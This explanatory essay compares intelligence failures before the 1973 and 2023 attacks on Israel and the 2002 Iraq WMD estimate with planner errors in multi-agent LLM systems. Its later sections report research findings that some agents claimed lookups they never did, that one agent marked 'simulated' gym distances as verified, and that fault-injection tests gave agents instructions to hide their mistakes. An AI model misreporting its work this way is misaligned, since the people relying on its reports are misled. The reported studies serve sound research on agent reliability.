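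The army had also set up red teams to challenge its assumptions about the protests along the fence and about Hamas's aims. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically. The protests turned out to be cover for placing explosives along the fence. Anyone who read the red teams' conclusions and the devil's advocate's papers that week would have found more support for the prevailing view than against it.

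### The last night

The first signs appeared at about 9 p.m. on 6 October 2023. Hamas was preparing rockets, its fighters were entering tunnels, and phones in Gaza were switching to Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers consulted by phone around midnight and again at about 3 a.m. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, so the officers treated the SIM cards as a weak signal. They decided that Hamas was running an exercise or, at worst, planning a small kidnapping, and sent a few specialist teams south. Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, had previously warned about this kind of deception, according to Ynetnews, but in the 3 a.m. call he repeated the same mistaken assumptions.

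The officers also didn't know that one of Unit 8200's collection systems was down from eleven that night until five. The unit's commander claims to have reported the fault, but no report reached the decision-makers. Stein argues that the lack of confirming intelligence affected how they interpreted the signs they did have. If they believed the system was working, the lack of intelligence from it would have looked like evidence that nothing was happening.

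Caution about sources made matters worse. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers decided not to tell the soldiers on the border about the signs because they were reluctant to reveal how they had learned of them. Even soldiers who would have drawn the right conclusion therefore lacked the information to do so.

### Was the assessment really to blame?

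Historians disagree about how much of the 1973 failure the Concept explains. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), attributes much more of it to Zeira personally. Israel had secret listening devices that could tap Egyptian communications. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira declined to activate them during the critical days and let Elazar and Dayan believe that the devices were on and had picked up nothing. Zeira has rejected the blame. If Bar-Joseph is right, the leaders were relying on silence from devices that were off, as their successors did in 2023, but in 1973 the head of intelligence knew it. A second team of analysts with a better theory wouldn't have solved that problem unless it could check for itself whether the devices were on.

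In *1973: The Road to War* (2013), Yigal Kipnis focuses on the politicians. Meir and Dayan had turned down Sadat's diplomatic approaches knowing that this might lead to war, so bad advice was not solely to blame. But they were willing to run that risk partly because they expected to be warned in time.

The timing of the mobilization is good evidence that the assessment mattered. The government called up a large part of the reserves within hours of Zamir's message, which came from outside Aman. The same leaders had held back the day before, though the Egyptian and Syrian armies were already in place. The assessment explains the delay in mobilizing better than it explains what followed, since Israel had also underestimated Egypt's missiles and relied too heavily on a thin line of forts.

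For 2023, the strongest competing explanation is political. The head of Aman's research division, Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March and July that Israel's internal crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to take risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning*. Stein argues that Netanyahu discounted such warnings because they conflicted with the government's priorities, and didn't question the belief in deterrence because it suited those priorities. A quiet Hamas in Gaza kept the Palestinians divided and made a Palestinian state less likely. Roll goes further and attributes the belief to a considerable extent to the political leadership, which means Aman was partly telling political leaders what they already thought.

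This is convincing about where the belief came from and why it lasted, but less so about the final weeks. Sa'ar's letters were about a general danger on several fronts, and as far as the published inquiries show, no officer presented the captured plan to the prime minister that year. The army could also move troops to the border on its own authority, as it had in September, but its commanders didn't on the last night because they thought they were watching an exercise.

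Other critics blame the way the army was built. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel, told Lappin (2025, *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*) that commanders are responsible for understanding the situation and that a doctrine of deterrence had replaced one of decisive victory. Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, blamed rigid central control. According to All Israel News, fewer than 700 soldiers were defending the border when some 5,000 people crossed it. Even without warning, many more troops, awake and in position, could probably have saved a lot of lives.

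But there were few troops largely because of the assessment. Commanders had reduced their number because they trusted the fence and expected a warning, and Aman had cut back its monitoring of Hamas's field commanders to concentrate on rockets. A single belief had weakened three seemingly separate defences (the fence, the warning system and the garrison), which engineers call a common-cause failure.

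Deception helped both attackers, and Hamas's was skilful. It staged conversations that it knew Israel would intercept, and it approached the fence so often that the sight became routine. The army concluded in a summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) that these tactics "reinforced this perception", which fairly describes their role. They don't explain why Israeli officers chose not to believe Hamas's plan, which Israel had.

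A panel of former senior officers under Major General Sami Turgeman came to a similar view in November 2025. It found that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that proper analysis of the available information could have prompted an alert, Israel National News reported. Its list of six causes began with a mistaken picture of Hamas and included the neglect of "Jericho Wall", a flawed organizational culture and poor decisions on the last night. The panel rated only ten of the army's 25 inquiries as professional and comprehensive, according to The Jewish Chronicle, so a better investigation may contradict some of their details.

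One such investigation, into the handling of "Jericho Wall", was still under way in July 2026. Its head, Major General Roni Numa, complained about officers who thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and its culture, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Neither panel had authority to examine the politicians. Israel's parliament passed a bill to create a state commission of inquiry in a preliminary vote, 65 to 50, on 25 November 2026. The bill still needed three more readings to become law, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

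## How did weak sources become a confident estimate on Iraq?

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and found no significant stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive the nuclear programme since 1991. Unlike Israel, which relied on one agency's assessment in 1973, the United States had several agencies with their own analysts, and nearly all of them endorsed the wrong conclusions.

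Three official inquiries studied the failure. The Senate Intelligence Committee and a British review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, both reported in July 2004. A presidential commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, reported in March 2005. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told President George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments.

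### An estimate in three weeks

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question of national security. In 2002 the National Intelligence Council, which worked for the director of central intelligence, organized the writing of these estimates. One of its officers oversaw a draft, representatives of the agencies met to argue over it, and an agency that couldn't accept a passage could add a dissent. This typically took three to six months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

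The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the same report. On 9 September 2002, with Congress debating war, Senator Richard Durbin asked for one. The council's officers took text from existing papers to save time, sent out a draft on 23 September and held a single all-day meeting two days later. The agencies' leaders approved the estimate on 1 October. The council skipped the usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because none of them had different views.

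*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the finished estimate, stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies thought Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also described mobile factories for biological agents, and judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They had high confidence in the chemical and biological judgments and moderate confidence in the nuclear one.

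The agencies had good reason to start out suspicious of Iraq. It had used chemical weapons and lied to United Nations inspectors for years. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they didn't want to underestimate it again. But when the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best information. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Robb-Silberman report, found that the CIA then had no sources of its own in Iraq dedicated to the weapons programmes. As a result, the estimate depended mostly on a few pieces of evidence.

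### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He claimed that Iraq had put biological weapons plants on trucks to hide them from inspectors, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one of the plants killed 12 workers. After the invasion, it emerged that his employer in Iraq had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began, and that travel records showed he was out of the country at the time of the supposed accident.

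German intelligence officers interviewed him but wouldn't give the Americans direct access to him. They passed his claims to the US Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent almost 100 reports to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. CIA analysts based assessments on those reports, and the assessments went into the estimate.

Nobody along this route established whether he was telling the truth. The Defense Department's service saw itself as a "conduit" and thought judging a source's credibility was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was. They called him "credible" in the estimate, apparently meaning only that his reports were plausible. Readers would naturally have assumed someone had vetted him.

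Meanwhile, the agencies' wording grew firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units, though the Americans still had no direct access to the source.

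Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball's account. The first was another asylum seeker, who withdrew his statements after the war. The second had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Department's intelligence service warned in May 2002 that this second source was a fabricator but didn't recall his report, and within two months analysts were using it again. American agencies never learned who had supplied the third report. The estimate described this sourcing as "multiple sensitive sources".

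Analysts also had technical support for Curveball's story, but it did not show that Iraq had built the mobile plants he described. Satellite pictures confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that his design for a mobile plant would work. A CIA officer objected that the pictures showed only that Curveball had been to the places, not that he knew of any weapons work there. One picture contradicted him by showing a wall across the path that the trucks supposedly took. Analysts discounted the wall and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

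After the invasion, soldiers found two suspicious trailers. Interviewers showed Curveball photographs of them, and he recognized components similar to those he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

### Who knew about the doubts?

The warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer met him for a medical evaluation and noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

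That autumn, a division chief in the CIA's operations branch had lunch with a German intelligence official, who said Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The division chief says he passed this on to colleagues, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The CIA's weapons analysts knew how much depended on Curveball and had heard many of the doubts about him, but they believed him.

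The two sides met on 19 December 2002 at the request of an assistant to the CIA's deputy director. One of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst argued equally hard that his reports were sound. The assistant regarded the analyst as the expert on the case, and his summary the next day played down the objections. The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball generally became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

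On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, he held up a vial of powder and said it could kill thousands of people if it were a biological weapon. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about the problems with Curveball. Tenet said nobody had told him either. His deputy, John McLaughlin, recalled only a passing reference to some issues. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

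### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear case depended mainly on physical evidence. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA believed the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the type needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges. It judged that Iraq probably wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

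The Energy Department was right. Iraq had used tubes of the same material and exactly the same dimensions in its rockets in 1996, and the department had published the measurements in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was expected to have expertise in conventional weapons, told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets. This opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident, but the center's two main rocket analysts later admitted they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

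In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned this down as unnecessary, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts treated Iraq's own explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, as a "cover story", so evidence for rockets could no longer count against centrifuges.

The CIA did have a reasonable argument, since Iraq wanted the tubes made to tolerances that seemed too tight for a simple rocket. The Iraq Survey Group also found this odd, especially since Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes at home. The group concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications partly to improve accuracy and partly because they feared their superiors.

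When the agencies met, those that specialized in intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. The estimate therefore reported the centrifuge theory as the view of "most agencies", a phrase that gave readers no way to tell which agencies understood centrifuges.

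The Energy Department, the CIA and the DIA agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they disagreed about which evidence showed it. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other purchases, efforts to keep nuclear scientists together and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. The Niger reports turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA and DIA said that they wouldn't have reached that conclusion without the tubes. So a reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view that the other evidence wasn't enough should have rejected the conclusion that both agencies endorsed.

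Only the State Department's intelligence bureau found no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons effort, though it believed Iraq was making a limited one. The estimate included the bureau's dissent at the end of the key judgments and the Energy Department's in brackets after the majority view. Readers who reached those passages could see that experts disagreed about the tubes.

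### Layering

The Senate committee and the WMD Commission both used the word "layering" for a habit that made the estimate sound more certain than it should have. An analyst takes an uncertain judgment as the premise of the next one and drops the doubts attached to it. The Senate committee's example came from the chemical weapons section of the estimate:

1. Satellite pictures showed a particular kind of tanker truck, which analysts took as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
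2. They therefore judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002.
3. From this they concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had added much of its stock in the past year.

Suppose that the first step is 80% likely to be right, and that each later step is 80% likely if the one before it is right. The agencies didn't put numbers on these steps, but the arithmetic shows how quickly doubt builds up. The chance that all three are right is

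0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

An analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report the third as 80% likely, when the chance that all three hold is 51%. With six such steps, that chance would fall to 26%. Iraq could still have been making chemical weapons even if the trucks had an innocent purpose, so other evidence could raise the probability of the conclusion above 51%, but there was very little other evidence in this case.

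The first layer was weaker than the analysts knew. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and analysts didn't know how much it had grown. Some of the increase in activity they saw probably just reflected the larger number of pictures. After the war, the imagery agency concluded that the trucks and cargo had probably been part of ordinary military maintenance and supply.

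Doubts also disappeared when analysts used a judgment about one subject to support a judgment about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. After Curveball's reports on biological weapons arrived, they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader would have taken the two judgments as separate grounds for concern, but much of the confidence in both came from Curveball.

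Finally, the public version left out doubt that the classified estimate had expressed. The classified estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), released that month, began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the public version left out. The commission traced the dropped caveats to an attempt to harmonize the two papers, which officials had been writing separately.

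### What the inquiries said about dissent and red teams

The Senate committee blamed "group think", the tendency of a group's members to conform to what they believe is its consensus. American agencies had red teams and devil's advocates to challenge assumptions, but the committee found no evidence that they had used them on whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. The committee took this as a sign of how strongly the agencies assumed that it did. The CIA did ask contractors to analyse the tubes, but the committee didn't count this as a challenge because the contractors worked for one day, used only information from the CIA and heard nothing from the agencies that disagreed.

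The WMD Commission agreed about the assumption but expected less from red teams. In 12 years the agencies hadn't produced a single paper on whether Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, might have destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very difficult to publish the idea even as a red-team exercise. The commission wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but called them an incomplete solution at best. It wanted analysts to test other explanations against each piece of evidence as it came in, before they settled on a theory.

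Such testing might not have produced the right answer. Even Saddam's senior commanders seem to have thought he still had the weapons. The commission said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss reports of this kind as disinformation.

The Joint Intelligence Committee didn't prevent similar mistakes in Britain. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) reported that Lord Butler's review found "serious flaws" in the intelligence behind the government's case for war. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, Britain had relied too heavily on Iraqi dissidents and had since withdrawn claims from agents in Iraq, including one about the recent production of biological agents. The committee had warned about the limits of the evidence.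 The government's public dossier of September 2002 left those warnings out, and Butler concluded that readers may have thought the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was (RFE/RL, 2004).

### Did politicians push the analysts?

The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies to exaggerate. All nine Republicans and eight Democrats on the committee approved the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, though they disagreed on some other questions about the war and left several subjects for a later inquiry. Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians and said any blame was collective.

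The WMD Commission also found that no analyst had changed a judgment under pressure, but it reported that analysts expected a war and that some sensed their managers wouldn't welcome doubts. An Energy Department analyst denied any political pressure, yet told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission's finding about pressure relies largely on analysts' accounts of their own motives. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice that pressure influenced them or may not want to admit it.

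The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the sharp change in the agencies' judgments in the 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but doesn't prove it. The dates count against influence as the main explanation. Curveball's reports led the agencies to raise their biological weapons estimate in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA adopted the centrifuge theory soon after the tubes came to light in 2001. Pressure more plausibly explains why officials didn't recheck the two claims later, when they had reason to.

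The WMD Commission wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate" how politicians used the intelligence, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the agencies needed more pushing or had already had too much. The Senate committee took up the question in its final reports, in 2008, and found that the intelligence of the time didn't support several of the administration's specific claims, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. On some points, then, the administration overstated the evidence even more than the agencies had.

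### Many agencies, one source

In 2002 the United States already had the range of assessors that the Agranat Commission had wanted for Israel, and its allies' services also believed that Iraq was hiding weapons. At a meeting in 2001, several foreign services judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but they were all judging the same man's story. The WMD Commission warned that when services exchange reports without identifying their sources, one person's claim can come back from several countries and look like confirmation. It thought such sharing was one reason Western agencies were nearly unanimous about Iraq.

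CIA analysts often couldn't tell whether a claim repeated across several reports came from several people or just one. The president's daily intelligence briefs made this worse, because a stream of short items on one subject made the evidence seem to be mounting even when every item came from the same source.

A separate agency did help in the case of the tubes. The Energy Department could disagree with the CIA because it had its own laboratories, its own centrifuge experts and the measurements of the Iraqi rocket. No American agency had anything comparable on the mobile laboratories. The agencies were in much the same position as nine subagents with one briefing, and most of them didn't know it. According to the commission, the officials who met to agree on the estimate weren't aware of how far its biological judgments depended on Curveball.

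## What happens when the error starts with the planner?

The inquiries into Israel and Iraq had to reconstruct who knew what from files and interviews. An AI team leaves a much fuller record, with its briefings, search results and reports in order. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used such records to study 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They asked where each error entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and how the agents responded to any contradiction.

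Most runs came from two systems. Magentic-One (29 runs) has a planner that directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and an agent that runs commands. In CaptainAgent (59 runs), the planner is a manager that assembles a group of agents with expert roles and hands them the task. Most tasks were questions that required some research. The researchers gave each complete record and a written procedure to a separate copy of Anthropic's model Claude. Claude had to find the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure and cite the step where it occurred.

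### Early errors and unused evidence

In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the error to the final failure was 67% of the run, so these teams typically did most of their work after the mistake. Human annotators had already marked each run's "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude placed the error earlier than they did in 37 of the 88 runs, usually because the plan or the list of known facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agents only acted on it at the decisive step.

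In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in some agent's input and no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

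This is unused evidence, like the captured Hamas plan in Aman's files. In the payments investigation, it would be the line in one of the nine reports about a rejected certificate.

The study includes only failed runs, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. When an agent notices a contradiction and fixes the error, the run is more likely to succeed and drop out of the sample. The figure does show that most of these teams had useful information at hand when they failed. However, Claude read the records knowing that the runs had failed, so a warning that seemed obvious to it may have been hard to pick out at the time.

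### New plans that keep the old belief

A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that had made the error or its planner flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or a verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it.

Magentic-One's planner keeps a progress ledger, which often detected that the team was going in circles. But the new plan typically gave the agents different tasks without correcting the mistaken belief behind the loop, and they got stuck again in a new way. A payments planner would make the same mistake if it sent all nine subagents back into the network after their searches found nothing. Restarting from an earlier point doesn't reliably help either. In 56 of the runs, the error was in the plan, the briefing or a rule about when to stop, and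 a restart would have repeated it.

### How many of these errors were the planner's?

Wang and colleagues sorted errors by the stage of work and the kind of information affected, not by which agent made them. Twenty-four errors began while an agent was choosing or revising a plan, an action or a delegation, but in each case the agent could have been a subagent deciding on its own work.

The clearest planner failures come from CaptainAgent. In a fifth of its failed runs, the error occurred before the group started work. The researchers attributed this to the manager, which had garbled the user's question or replaced it with another before passing it to the agents. None of the Magentic-One failures started this way, which suggests that how often this error happens depends heavily on the system.

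The study has serious limits. No human annotators checked Claude's work, though every step it cited can be looked up in the records. The researchers expect a human check would change some of the error-type labels. All the tasks were question answering or programming in sandboxes (closed test environments), and no run changed a system that other people depend on, so the results don't show how much damage such errors would do in a live payment network.

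In about 16 of Magentic-One's 29 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked one of the planner's calls, and the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those teams might have found and used the contrary evidence if the planner had kept running.

### Four common planning faults

A planner can give its team the wrong goal, as CaptainAgent's manager did. Checking the subagents' work against their briefings doesn't expose this fault, because the work may follow the briefing perfectly. A verifier that gets the wrong task from the planner will also check the answer against that task. In six of the runs that Claude examined, a verifier approved a bad result after a corrupted handoff.

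A plan can also fail to specify that one step needs the result of another. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, gives the example of an agent that has to modify code and then run tests. If a planner assigned these jobs to two subagents at the same time, the tests might run on the old code and pass. Each subagent would have done its job, and the planner would take the passing test as evidence that the new code worked. In many agents, the correct order exists only in the text the model is reading, so nothing prevents the steps from running out of order. Wei cites a 2025 benchmark in which GPT-4, by now a very old model, had a 15% gap between its ability to plan simple sequences and its ability to plan jobs with branching dependencies.

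A constraint is lost when a limit that the user set never reaches the subagents. For example, the engineer might tell the planner that nobody may restart the payment server during trading hours, and the planner might leave this out because it seems irrelevant to a search of the network. A subagent that then restarts the server to test an idea hasn't disobeyed its briefing. Such omissions are hard to notice because the briefing still reads as complete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents in 15,882 runs. When part of a message's content was missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, compared with 20.7% across all types of damage.

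Finally, a planner can invent a fact. If the planner had no record of anyone checking all the certificates that morning, the payments briefing's claim that someone did would be an example. Inventions by planners or other agents started 25 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied. Some agents reported lookups they had never done. Others passed a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. The share ranged from 7% of Magentic-One's failures to 39% of CaptainAgent's.

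### The same error, given to one agent or to all

Records of failed runs can't show whether an error does more damage when every agent receives it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this directly. They used three models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents worked in six different arrangements:

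- a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next
- a parallel vote
- a debate
- a hierarchy
- a loop with a limited number of rounds of feedback
- a mesh of interconnected agents

The researchers compared runs on the same question with and without an error, keeping everything else fixed. To create the error, a model made a small, fluent edit to the text, such as changing a name, a date or a quantity. The error was either in the task input that the agents shared or in the input to a single agent. Another model then judged whether the final answer was correct.

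Averaged over the six arrangements, an error in the shared input cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. The shared error did more damage in every combination of model and arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8% and the feedback loop's from 34% to 28%.

This is to be expected when agents share an error. If the date is wrong in the shared input, no agent receives the correct one, so the team can recover only if an agent notices an inconsistency or already knows the answer.

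A shared input reproduces the most important feature of a mistaken briefing, which is that many agents start from the same false statement. It most closely resembles the case where someone else has misled the planner, because the error is in the material before any agent begins. If the planner instead makes an honest mistake, the user's original message is still correct and still somewhere in the system, so a subagent that can read it may find the mistake. Real subagents may also have search tools, but the researchers left tool-using teams for later work.

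A bad briefing could be worse in other respects. A random edit to one date leaves the rest of the text intact, including any details that conflict with the new date. A planner working from a false theory may leave out the details that conflict with it, and later it judges the reports by the same theory. The experiment is good evidence that shared errors do much more damage than local ones, but it doesn't show how many points would be lost to a real planner's mistake.

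A second test by Yu and colleagues suggests that these mistakes are also hard to trace. They disabled the first agent in a team and tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' work. When they considered only how much each agent's own work had changed, they identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. When they also allowed for changes inherited from earlier agents, the figure rose to 77%. An engineer reviewing a failed payments investigation could easily blame the subagent with the strangest report for a mistake that came from the planner's briefing.

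### Experiments that sabotage the planner

Engineers often test a system by deliberately adding faults, a method called fault injection. Several groups have tested teams of AI agents this way, but most put the faults somewhere other than the planner.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that hierarchical teams lost the least performance when one agent was faulty. In its main tests, however, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as a coder or a debater. The agent at the top of each hierarchy was sound and could compare several answers, so the finding doesn't show what happens when that agent is faulty.

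A smaller test in the same paper does compare the two. The researchers rewrote one agent's standing instructions so that it would make mistakes the others would struggle to notice, then scored the team on programming problems. In Camel, a system in which one agent gives instructions and another carries them out, the team scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the other agent was. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

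Both differences are in the expected direction, but each amounts to only seven or eight of the set's 164 problems, so chance could explain either one. The models were GPT-3.5 and others of its era. The faulty agents also had instructions to hide their mistakes, which makes them more like a planner with aims of its own than one that is honestly mistaken.

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified faults by type instead of by the agent responsible. Two of the types are close to planner faults. For one, the researchers corrupted plans, for example by adding circular dependencies between steps or tools that didn't exist. For the other, they made the user's request vague or contradictory. They then took the tasks each system could normally solve and measured how many it still solved with the fault. The table compares MetaGPT, which passes work down a line, with Table-Critic, in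 which a judge can send an answer back for correction.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% still solved | over 89% still solved |
| Vague or contradictory request | at most 14% | 17–41% |

Table-Critic recovered from nearly all the bad plans, probably because its agents still had the original question to compare the work with. It did much worse when the request itself was corrupt. In the Qwen experiment, too, the worst damage came from errors that left no agent with a correct version.

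The scores for corrupt requests probably exaggerate the problem, though. One of the researchers' examples requires a 10% discount on orders over $100 but forbids any discount above $5, so no team could satisfy it, however good its planner.

Jia and colleagues also removed critical information from agents' work, which is similar to losing a constraint. MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of its usual tasks, because later agents could find the missing information in a shared message pool. Camel has no such pool and solved about 67%. So a lost constraint seems to matter a lot less if subagents can read more than the briefing.

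Zhou and colleagues did not damage the controller's first message to the team, because doing so could stop the work from starting. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can damage agents' messages, model calls and tool calls, but leaves workflow and coordination faults for later. Of the tens of thousands of runs with deliberate faults so far, very few test a planner that has misunderstood its task.

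### Do stronger planners make fewer mistakes?

Stronger planners probably make fewer bad plans on any given task, but direct evidence is scarce. None of these studies gave the same tasks to weaker and stronger planners and counted the bad plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It needed naturally occurring bad plans to test how well planners revise their work, and took them from the output of weaker models. This suggests that weaker planners make more of these mistakes, but it doesn't show how many more. Users may also give stronger planners longer and harder jobs, in which case the share of jobs with a bad briefing might not fall.

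The evidence on whether stronger models recover from faults is better, but mixed. Jia and colleagues found that in MetaGPT, GPT-5 still solved 45% of its usual tasks after they inserted false information, compared with 23% for the weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 also coped better with plans that couldn't be carried out (56% against 44%).

But the two models' order reversed when recovery meant disobeying an instruction. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust another agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the team solved only 6% of its usual tasks, because the judge nearly always obeyed. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 71%, because the judge often ignored the instruction and questioned the work. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the numbers may no longer apply. The mechanism may still apply, because a subagent that follows instructions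 more faithfully will also be more likely to follow bad ones.

A larger model didn't protect the teams in the Qwen experiment either. The 122-billion-parameter model was the most accurate in every arrangement when there were no errors, but an error in the shared input still lowered its teams' accuracy by 21 to 33 points, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. A better model also can't use information it never receives. Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a different model recovered at most 4.5% of the failures caused by damaged messages, while changing how information moved between the agents recovered 19% to 27%.

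Planners can often repair a bad plan if someone tells them what is wrong with it. In one test, He and colleagues took working plans for maths problems, removed a step, and told the planner in plain language what to add. The repaired plan produced the right answer 86% of the time when the planner could see and rewrite the whole plan, but only 13% of the time when it saw just the part that needed changing. The planner in the payments investigation can see its whole plan, but nobody has told it that the plan never checks the certificate.

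## Do subagents notice and report a bad briefing?

A planner can often repair a bad plan once someone tells it what is wrong. Subagents are well placed to tell it, since they work directly with the material. But a subagent's objection corrects the briefing only if the subagent has evidence against the briefing, recognizes that the briefing is wrong, and reports the problem, and the planner then believes the report.

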